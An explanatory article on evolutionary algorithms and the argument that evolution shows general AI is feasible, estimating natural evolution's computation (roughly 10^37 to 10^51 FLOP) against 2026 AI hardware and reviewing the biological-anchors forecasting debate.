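# Evolutionary computation as a route to general AI: the cost of simulating evolution and the shortcuts

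## What evolutionary computation is and why it is taken as a route to general AI

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science that solves problems by imitating natural selection. A program called an evolutionary algorithm keeps a collection of candidate solutions, scores them, drops the poor ones and makes new candidates by altering or mixing the good ones. It repeats this process, often for thousands of rounds. Engineers use these algorithms to design physical devices, draw up schedules and shape neural networks.

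Evolutionary computation also figures in a more speculative debate about whether people can build general AI, meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer or foresight. Some philosophers and AI researchers infer that people should be able to produce general AI, conceivably by running a comparable process on a computer. The strength of this inference depends on how much computation natural selection amounted to, how much of it a designed search could avoid, and whether intelligence evolved on Earth by unusual luck, all of which are hard to determine.

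### The evolutionary loop

Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, describe a few design choices followed by a cycle. In order, the programmer and then the program do the following:

1. The programmer picks an encoding, a data structure that can stand for any candidate solution, such as a string of bits, a list of numbers or a piece of code. The set of all candidates that the encoding can express is the search space.
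2. The program creates a starting population, usually at random.
3. It scores each candidate with a fitness function. The programmer need not know the right answer, only how to grade an attempt.
4. It selects parents, favouring high scores.
5. It makes offspring by mutation, which changes one parent at random, or by recombination, which mixes parts of several parents.
6. It decides which parents and offspring go into the next generation, and returns to step 3 until some candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

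Only two of these parts depend on the problem: the fitness function, and the rule that turns an encoded string (the genotype) into the thing it describes (the phenotype). Selection uses only the scores, so the same code can evolve a crane controller or a solar cell. Eiben and Smith warn, though, that being able to set up the search for a problem doesn't guarantee that the search will make progress.

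A small example can be worked by hand. The candidates are strings of eight bits, and a string's fitness is the number of 1s in it, so the best possible string is 11111111. The population has four members. In each round, the two with the highest fitness become parents, with ties broken at random. Copies of the two parents swap their last four bits to form two children, and mutation then flips one random bit in each child. The two parents and two children make up the next generation.

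| Generation | Population, with scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 01100100 (3), 10010110 (4), 00101000 (2), 11010001 (4) | 3.25 |
| 1 | 10010110 (4), 11010001 (4), 00010001 (2), 11110110 (6) | 4.00 |
| 2 | 11110110 (6), 11010001 (4), 11110101 (6), 11010111 (6) | 5.50 |
| 3 | 11110110 (6), 11010111 (6), 11111111 (8), 10010110 (4) | 6.00 |

In the first round the parents are 1001|0110 and 1101|0001. Swapping tails gives 10010001 and 11010110. Mutation then flips the first bit of 10010001, which lowers its score, and the third bit of 11010110, which raises its score. The worse child drops out a round later. The better one becomes a parent twice, and its first four bits end up in the winning string. The run took ten scorings, in a search space of 2^8 = 256 strings. The random flips here are more helpful than average, to keep the example short. One scoring was wasted because the last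 child in generation 3 repeats a string from generation 0, and the algorithm keeps no record of what it has already tried.

The example works because the fitness function rewards partial success. Suppose it gave 1 point to 11111111 and 0 to everything else. All the other strings would then score the same, so the search would be blind guessing, which takes 256 tries on average. With a hundred bits, blind guessing would take about 10^30 tries, while a fitness function that counts 1s would still let the search improve one bit at a time. Eiben and Smith state the general condition that similar candidates must have similar fitness. Nobody knows how far the search space of possible minds meets this condition, and much of the debate about evolving general AI depends on the answer.

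The main families of evolutionary algorithm developed separately and merged in the 1990s. Genetic algorithms, which John Holland set out in 1975, evolve strings of symbols, traditionally bits, as in the example. Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel designed for engineering problems, randomly perturb a vector of numbers and move it towards the perturbations that scored best. Genetic programming, the subject of a 1992 book by John Koza, evolves computer programs and scores them by running them. An older branch, Lawrence Fogel's evolutionary programming of the 1960s, aimed at artificial intelligence from the start.

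### Measuring the cost

Arguments about evolving intelligence often involve estimates of very large amounts of computation. Total computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s or sometimes FLOPS. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 9 × 10^19 FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^19 and 10^25 differ by six orders of magnitude.

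For an evolutionary algorithm the bill is roughly

total FLOP = candidates per generation × generations × FLOP per fitness evaluation.

The last factor usually dominates. A run with 1,000 candidates over 10,000 generations requires 10^7 evaluations. If each evaluation takes 10^12 FLOP, the whole run takes 10^19 FLOP, and the machine above finishes in under three hours. If each evaluation requires simulating a brain as it grows up and learns, which might take, say, 10^18 FLOP, the same run takes more than three hundred years.

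### From evolution to general AI

The comparison between building a mind and evolving one is as old as the field of AI. Alan Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. Since the first attempt would probably not be good, an experimenter would have to build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing likened the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness "is not restricted to random mutations" and can think of a change that might fix it.

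In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) used the comparison to argue that AI was feasible. He pointed out that intelligence had evolved more than once, in octopuses and birds as well as mammals, and wrote that these examples "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He drew an analogy with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Once engines were powerful enough, people outdid the birds within decades. Moravec thought AI still lacked the computing power it needed, and estimated that the computers of the day had about a millionth of the processing power of the human nervous system.

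A later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), makes the inference explicit. Moravec argues that if a device is too difficult for human technology to design, we should not expect to find it in nature, and that if something has evolved, designing its equal is "not an impossibly difficult task". He joins the two statements with "conversely", but they are logically equivalent, so neither supports the other and the support has to come from his account of design.

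That account starts from the fact that finding the best arrangement of many parts by trial takes a number of tries that grows exponentially with the number of parts. With twenty parts and ten options for each, there are 10^20 arrangements. Somebody who builds in stages, settling five sub-assemblies of four parts each, needs only about 5 × 10^4 tries plus some overall planning, though the result is less than perfect. Evolution also had to build in stages, from molecules to cells to organs to animals. Moravec concludes that evolution and engineers face the same obstacle and get around it in the same way. This makes it plausible that there is no barrier in principle. It gives much less support to "short order", since evolution had a planet and a few billion years for its trials.

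*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a short typescript filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, responded to Moravec within weeks. It shares his general optimism but doubts his conclusion. It argues that even a billion times the computing power of 1976 might not be enough with the ideas then current, and that existing computers might already be enough with better ones. It also objects to arguing for neural networks on the grounds that animals have them, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". This objection doesn't affect Moravec's main inference, which is from what evolved to what people can design, but it weakens any assumption that engineers should follow nature's route.

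David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument its standard philosophical form. Its premises are that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that, if evolution did so, people can produce AI before long. It concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "before long" means within centuries, and defeaters include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. The second premise rests on the idea that people can use intelligence, which evolution lacked, and so should be much faster.

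Chalmers lists four possible objections. Evolution may have had supernatural help, relied on processes that no machine can copy, needed a history too complex to repeat, or needed an enormous amount of luck. He therefore refines the wording to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believes in divine help or extraordinary luck must then reject the opening premise, and the conditional becomes easier to accept. The objection about a history too complex to repeat still applies to the conditional, because it concerns what people can do.

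### Two arguments that share a beginning

Chalmers leaves open how people would produce AI. He mentions artificial evolution as one possibility beside brain emulation, direct programming and machine learning. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom saw that the case looks quite different depending on the method. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split it in two. Their argument from problem difficulty treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem is not too hard, and trusts engineers to solve it in some way or other. Their argument from evolutionary algorithms proposes to run the search again on fast computers. (They write "genetic algorithms" for evolutionary algorithms of every kind.)

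| Premise | Problem difficulty | Evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution produced human intelligence. | needed | needed |
| If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. | needed | needed |
| If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers. | needed | – |
| If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long. | needed | – |
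| Computers will before long be fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, the cumulative optimization power of the natural selection behind human intelligence. | – | needed |

"Non-hard" means, roughly, that evolution produces human-level intelligence without extraordinary luck. Both arguments assume this, but the existence of humans alone cannot establish it, because any species able to ask the question would find that its own evolution had produced intelligence.

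The argument from problem difficulty moves from what evolution achieved to what engineers can achieve, so it needs some reason to think that engineers are good at this kind of problem. Shulman and Bostrom insist that this reason must come from outside the argument, because otherwise the reasoning is circular. But somebody confident enough in engineers would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, and then the appeal to evolution adds no support.

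Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, proposed that engineers retrace the evolution of animal minds in small steps, building commercially useful robots at each stage. The history of vertebrate nervous systems would guide them, and they would not need a grand theory. By his comparison, the memory of large computers grew as much in a decade as the largest nervous systems had grown in a hundred million years, a ratio of ten million. This compares only size, and computer memory has no particular ability until somebody programs it. Still, the proposal shows that the argument from problem difficulty does not require running an evolutionary algorithm.

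The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on computation rather than human insight. This makes it attractive because people can estimate how much computation is needed and compare that with what computers deliver. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a straightforward rerun of evolution would take far more computation than any computer they could foresee could provide, so the argument came to depend on how much a cleverer search would save. It also assumes that fast computers can recreate evolution's "optimization power", which is true only if the encoding, the fitness function and the environment let selection work as well as it did in nature. In the eight-bit example with the all-or-nothing fitness function, a faster computer would only make guesses more quickly.

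### Replaying evolution, directing it, and using it as a tool

"Evolving AI" can refer to any of three projects, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The most literal approach is to replay natural evolution by simulating nervous systems, bodies and surroundings much as they were, and waiting for intelligence to appear. Nobody has tried this at close to the required scale. It is mostly useful because the computation it would take gives a rough upper limit on what an evolutionary route could require.

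A second approach is to evolve a mind without faithfully simulating natural evolution. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be more efficient to build an artificial selection environment that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving rather than quick reflexes or resistance to parasites. Existing work is far from this goal. Miikkulainen and Forrest, who compared evolutionary computation with biology in 2021, describe simulated creatures whose neural networks evolved to run, turn and hit. Researchers packaged those networks as modules, from which pursuit, evasion and attack evolved, then packaged these new behaviours as modules to get fight-or-flight behaviour. People designed every step to a new level of organisation. In nature, such steps happened without a designer, as when single cells gave rise to bodies or solitary animals to societies, but Miikkulainen and Forrest found no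 evolutionary algorithm that had made a major one by itself. They also point out that the usual algorithms use small populations and strong selection, which makes them fast but can make them settle early on a mediocre solution.

The remaining project, by far the most common, uses evolutionary search as one tool within ordinary AI engineering. For instance, an evolutionary algorithm (EA) may choose the structure of a neural network, while gradient descent trains the weights by computing how each one affects the error and adjusting them all to reduce it. People supply the building blocks, the training method and the test, so evolution doesn't have to discover intelligence from scratch. Success here is some evidence that engineers can build general AI with the help of evolution, but it has little bearing on whether computers could match the whole of natural selection. Eiben and Smith repeat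 a saying from the field that explains the tool's appeal: "an EA is the second best solver for any problem". An expert can often build a better solver for one particular problem, but doing so may take years.

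## How much computation natural evolution used, and how that compares with today's computers

A literal replay of natural evolution is the only version of the evolutionary route for which people can estimate from biology how much computation it would take. They usually guess how much nervous activity there was at a typical moment and multiply it by the length of time that animals have had neurons. The inputs are rough, and published estimates range from about 10^37 to more than 10^51 FLOP, all far beyond what the computers of 2026 can deliver.

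### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom first ask which parts of evolution an engineer would need to repeat. There are some 4–6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, but computers run on electricity, so nobody has to re-evolve the chemistry that supplies cells with energy. If the discoveries that matter for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, the relevant history is less than a billion years long and involves much smaller populations, such as the roughly 10^19 insects alive today.

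Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals, because scoring a candidate mind would plausibly mean simulating its brain as it develops, learns and acts. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons and a honeybee just under 10^6, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They assume every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which they regard as generous, and get 10^24 neurons. They multiply this by ten to cover other animals, such as small crustaceans, birds, reptiles and mammals, which makes 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or under 10^18 neurons in all.

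The computation needed to simulate one neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The table applies each per-neuron estimate to 10^25 neurons and assumes that a billion years of evolution are simulated in one year, which means running 10^9 times faster than nature did. Multiplying by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7, gives the totals in the last column.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s needed to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
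|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-level model that lumps neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Extremely simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multi-compartment model, which treats parts of the cell separately | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

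Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end does not, because their least demanding neuron model gives 10^34. Reaching 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, or one operation every 17 minutes.

The slip matters somewhat to their conclusion that even another century of Moore's law (the long-running trend towards cheaper computing) would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to improve by an order of magnitude. At that pace, a century of progress would add fifteen orders of magnitude and take a machine like the K computer to 10^31 FLOP/s, exactly the bottom of the printed range. Their claim holds with the corrected figure of 10^34, because the machine would still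 be three orders of magnitude short.

### The evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written while she was working with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report tried to predict when AI developers would be able to afford enough computation to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI is not the same as general AI, but a system that matched people in virtually all cognitive domains would presumably qualify. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* compares the training of an AI model with several quantities from biology, which Cotra calls anchors. The evolution anchor is the total computation in the nervous systems of all animals from the earliest neurons to modern humans.

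She needs three inputs:

- Time. Animals separated from other complex life about 6 × 10^8 years ago, and nearly all animals have neurons. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10^16.
- Population. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a phylum of mostly tiny worms, are alive today. Cotra assumes that 10^21 ancestors of roughly this kind were alive at any given moment.
- Computation per animal. The much-studied nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), so Cotra allows 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm.

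The population therefore performs 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP every second, and over 10^16 seconds this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra infers that the average ancestor of humans was very small, because tiny animals have probably been about as numerous throughout the period, while humans were rare or absent for almost all of it. Worms therefore represent human ancestry in this sum, even though today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP every second, nearly as much as the worms.

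Performing 10^41 FLOP in a single year would take a computer running at 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s, about a third of the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. The estimates are this close partly by luck, because two differences between them cancel. *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's worms have 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, around a thirtieth of the number that Shulman and Bostrom count. But she assumes about 30 FLOP/s per neuron, thirty times their lowest figure. The remaining gap comes from the different lengths of time.

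At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, insects alone would perform 10^27 FLOP every second, a hundred times as much as Cotra's worms. So the assumption that worm-sized nervous systems did most of the computing depends on assigning few FLOP/s to each neuron, and 10^41 FLOP is near the low end of the estimates that counting neurons can produce.

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to simulate a nervous system. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) notes that published estimates for the human brain, collected by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If estimates for a worm spanned even half as many orders of magnitude, the estimated total for evolution would shift by several orders of magnitude.

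Cotra says she spent less time on this anchor than on the others, and that it may omit the evolution of the precursors of true neurons. She adds that for animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Her estimate also does not include the animals' surroundings. She thought engineers could reduce the requirement by improving on nature, for instance with smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. But she kept the central figure at 10^41, partly as an "easy fudge" to make up for what she had left out.

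### A check from Earth's energy supply

The researcher Ege Erdil approached the problem through Earth's energy supply rather than by counting animals. Computing takes energy, and the amount of energy that reaches Earth is fairly well known. If physics limits how much computing one joule can do, the energy supply limits how much computing evolution can have done. Ahuja and Schmidt lay out the calculation.

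It starts from Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, E is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, which would be enough for about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then makes four downward adjustments:

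- One FLOP probably took evolution between 100 and 1,000 erasures, which removes two to three orders of magnitude.
- Real physical systems are much less efficient than the Landauer limit, which removes four to five.
- Most of the energy did nothing for evolution, which removes two to three.
- Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin rather than 3, which removes two.

Together, the adjustments lower the estimate by ten to thirteen orders of magnitude, to between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil uses 10^36, which gives a total of 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. With the most extreme adjustments, the total could be as low as 10^43 or as high as 10^46 FLOP.

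Ahuja and Schmidt thought this too high, because the average joule of sunlight surely produced less computation than a joule in a human being. They replaced the Landauer limit with human efficiency. Their upper bound was 2 × 10^40 FLOP when they divided the brain's FLOP/s by the whole body's energy use, and 6 × 10^40 when they divided it by the brain's energy use alone. Both are a little below Cotra's 10^41. Their best guesses were much lower, at about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

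The human brain's energy efficiency cannot explain most of this drop. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The Landauer limit at 300 kelvin, with Erdil's adjustments for erasures and waste, gives about 3 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, so Erdil had already assumed an efficiency close to a brain's.

The difference must lie in how much of the energy went into computing. Over a billion years Earth takes in about 4 × 10^33 joules, which at the brain's efficiency would yield 2 × 10^47 FLOP. An estimate of 6 × 10^40 therefore requires that only about one joule in three million powered computation, and Ahuja and Schmidt don't explain in their write-up where that fraction comes from. The fraction isn't absurd, since plants capture something like a thousandth of the sunlight, animals eat only part of what plants make, and nervous tissue uses a small share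 of what animals eat. But Erdil's fraction was between a hundredth and a thousandth, and changing this one number can move the estimate from about 10^41 to about 10^45. The energy argument is useful for setting an upper limit, since evolution cannot have used more energy than was available, but it gives only weak support to Cotra's particular figure.

Simulating evolution could also take more resources than an upper bound on the computing that animals did would imply. Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself.

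### Against the chips of 2026

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases on AI and computing hardware, the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It produced Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times larger. Developers have become secretive about their training, so there may well be larger runs that nobody outside has measured. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used in the largest language-model runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, which would narrow the gap by one order of magnitude.

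A more generous comparison is between the anchor and the combined capacity of all the AI chips in the world. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures that capacity in equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. It converts other chips to H100 equivalents using their peak rate of 8-bit operations, which for an H100 is about 2 × 10^15 a second. These low-precision operations require less work than the arithmetic used to rate older supercomputers, so counting each one as a FLOP overstates the chips' capacity by comparison.

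By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If the total has grown at the same rate, it is equivalent to around 50 million H100s in late 2026, which can perform 10^23 operations per second. Running at peak speed for a full year, they would perform about 3 × 10^30 operations. The last column of the table shows how long all these chips would need for each estimate.

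| Estimate | Total FLOP | FLOP/s needed to finish in a year | Years for all AI chips of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, best guesses | 2 × 10^37 to 9 × 10^37 | 6 × 10^29 to 3 × 10^30 | 6 to 30 million |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bounds | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 | 6 × 10^32 to 2 × 10^33 | 6 to 20 billion |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 3 × 10^33 | 30 billion |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected low end | 3 × 10^41 | 10^34 | 100 billion |
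| Erdil | 10^45 | 3 × 10^37 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 4 × 10^51 | 10^44 | 10^21 |

For Cotra's figure, the chips would have to run for more than twice the age of the universe.

Hardware has improved faster than Shulman and Bostrom's trend suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or 3 × 10^21 operations per second. That is five and a half orders of magnitude more than the K computer fourteen years earlier, whereas the trend would have given about two. But much of the gain comes from lower precision and enormous budgets, and neither can provide such large gains indefinitely. Performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, and with a constant budget, going from Grok 4's training run to 10^41 FLOP would take more than eighty years.

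If training runs could keep growing fivefold a year, they would reach 10^41 FLOP around 2046, but the energy required makes this very unlikely. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that these chips need over 10 gigawatts, which works out at about 3 × 10^12 operations per joule. Epoch's power figures cover only the chips, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much, so the practical figure at the start of 2026 was about 1.5 × 10^12. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that efficiency has been improving by about 40% a year, which suggests about 2 × 10^12 for late 2026. This assumes chips run at their peak, but real programs often keep them busy less than half the time, so 10^12 useful operations per joule is a fair estimate for current hardware.

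On that basis, 10^41 FLOP would take 10^29 joules. The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year, so replaying evolution would take about 170 million years' worth of the world's energy use. Earth receives 10^29 joules from the Sun in 25,000 years. Even at the peak efficiency of 2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, the replay would take about 80 million years' worth of the world's energy use.

Better chips would reduce the energy needed to replay evolution, but only up to a limit. Even if computers reached the Landauer limit at room temperature, the replay would need between 50 and 500 years of present world energy use, assuming 100 to 1,000 erasures per operation, as in Erdil's calculation. Only reversible computing, which is experimental and avoids erasing information, could in principle do better. A longer run of Moore's law therefore wouldn't make a full-scale replay feasible, and anyone who wants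 to evolve general AI will need a process that takes many orders of magnitude less computation than natural selection did.

### What the anchor was for

The evolution anchor requires the most computation of the six in Cotra's forecast, about 10^41 FLOP, and she did not expect anybody to perform that much. Ahuja and Schmidt call it a "soft upper bound". The reasoning is that natural selection is a search procedure that produced human intelligence with about that much computation. Engineers could copy it if they found nothing better, and a better procedure would need less.

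The bound is uncertain because each step in the reasoning behind it could be wrong. The figure could be off by several orders of magnitude or leave out the computation needed to simulate the environment. Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck, in which case the same amount of computation might usually produce nothing intelligent.

The other anchors give much lower figures. Three are based on a neural network that performs about ten times as many operations per second as a human brain. They differ in their "horizon", which is roughly how much experience the network needs before it is clear whether a change helped or hurt. All the medians below assume 2020 algorithms.

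| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, scaled up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
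| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The 10% weight is Cotra's probability that the true requirement lies roughly where the evolution anchor puts it. She was much more confident in the anchor as an upper bound, giving a 90% probability that this much computation or less would be enough. She thought somebody could defend a probability of only 75%, but could not see how anyone would defend less than 50%. For the cases where this much computation would not be enough, her model assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

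One of her reasons was that AI had already done far better than a comparison with evolution would predict. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. By her estimate, our ancestors used that much in less than a second. If AI training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny creatures like jellyfish. Her other main reason was that a training run of 10^41 FLOP would be so much larger than anything anybody has experience with that few experts could be confident it would fail.

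Both are reasons to think that 10^41 FLOP would be enough for some form of machine learning, which doesn't mean it would be enough to replay evolution. AlphaStar learned mainly by gradient descent, and its success shows that people have better methods than natural selection for some tasks. This makes 10^41 FLOP a safer upper bound, but it also makes the evolutionary route to it less relevant.

### The dispute over biological anchors

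The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, he holds that progress in AI depends on new paradigms, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He therefore expects the algorithms that eventually produce general AI to look nothing like those of 2020, and sees little use in estimating how much computation the 2020 ones would need. Someone using the same approach in an earlier decade might have supposed that ELIZA, a simple chat program of the 1960s, would rival GPT-3 on a big enough computer.

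In another analogy for the worry, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a Victorian scientist trying to predict the first spaceship by extrapolating the growth of ocean liners until they were as large as the Moon. Ship size was easy to measure, but spaceflight depended on the invention of the rocket.

Some people who replied to Yudkowsky, including Carl Shulman, argued that progress in software has depended on computing power. On this view, researchers find good algorithms for a given amount of hardware fairly soon after they get it. New paradigms do occur, but they don't delay progress for long, so computation is still a reasonable basis for forecasts. Jennifer Lin, another critic of Cotra's report, thought that AI might need a paradigm more efficient than deep learning, and that the breakthroughs could take well over thirty years. This doubt about paradigms led Lin to consider that AI might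 come later than Cotra expected, though it had led Yudkowsky to expect it sooner.

Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against the evolution anchor than against the others. The other anchors assume that 2020-style networks will keep improving predictably, whereas the evolution anchor, at least as an upper bound, relies on a procedure known to have worked once. If a new paradigm reduced the computation AI needs, the bound would still be true but less interesting. However, giving the anchor a 10% weight means using it as a forecast of how much computation AI will actually need, and this argument doesn't support that use.

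Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, would have cut that weight to 3%. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he reasoned that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. Developers now train networks by gradient descent, which seems to do much better, so they are unlikely to need anything like the computation that evolution used. Because the evolution anchor requires the most computation, lowering its weight makes the forecast date earlier. But the effect is only moderate, because Cotra's distribution already put 80% on anchors that require less computation, and her median date depended mainly on those.

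The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the forecast was mostly an assumption about Moore's law. If computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, it will eventually be cheap enough for anything, including a simulation of all animal evolution. This is a fair warning about the high end of the forecast, where the energy figures above suggest that the trend would end before computing became cheap enough. It applies less to the anchors that require less computation.

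### How the forecast turned out

Six years of data have since settled some of this. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with foreseeing that more computation would drive progress in AI and that developers would spend heavily on it. Her forecasts of spending and of the price of computing were close, but her headline result, a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI, was not. By the time of the review, informed guesses ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 in 2022.

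Alexander attributes the error mainly to algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computation. Cotra had relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than on such a narrow test, and assumed a halving every two to three years.

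Algorithmic efficiency for the most advanced models has been growing about threefold a year, much faster than the roughly 30% Cotra expected. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between a hard task and an easy one, where researchers have already made most of the available gains, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Combined with the growth in hardware and spending, the gains in efficiency made "effective" computation grow 10.7-fold a year, against a forecast of 3.6-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into the researcher Tom Davidson's model, a descendant of Cotra's, its estimate for general AI moved to 2030.

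Reviewing the objections, Alexander finds that no paradigm shift has occurred on the scale Yudkowsky seemed to predict. The largest departure from trend came around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, and he judges it too small to upset the forecast. But Yudkowsky had also argued that general AI would come before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better. Alexander thinks this was basically right. He also credits Nostalgebraist with spotting that the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on very little evidence, and Hobbhahn with guessing that progress would be faster. Hobbhahn had added that the model was overconfident because it treated such uncertain quantities as single fixed numbers.

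We can learn little from the review about whether the evolution anchor was any good. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so a forecast based only on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would have given almost the same date. He leaves open whether the method worked as intended or was lucky. He also gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10^41. The 10^45 figure is the result of Erdil's energy calculation.

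### Fifty seconds of evolution

Cotra's comparison with AlphaStar has become much more lopsided. At 10^25 FLOP per second, her ancestral population would have taken about 50 seconds to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training. If undisclosed runs have reached 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the population would have needed between eight and nine minutes to match them.

Models trained on this scale can do work that takes skilled people many hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks, mostly in software. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

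All of this is consistent with the evolution anchor as an upper bound, since the true requirement could be 10^28 FLOP and the bound 10^41, but it makes the bound nearly useless for prediction. Cotra placed 20% on the evolution anchor and beyond, reflecting a concern, reasonable when she wrote, that machine learning would stall until it had used nearly as much computation as evolution. That 20% now looks much too high. Ahuja and Schmidt similarly wrote in 2023 that biological comparisons had become less informative because researchers could extrapolate from the performance of actual models. At the time, GPT-4 had used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to about two seconds of evolution's computation.

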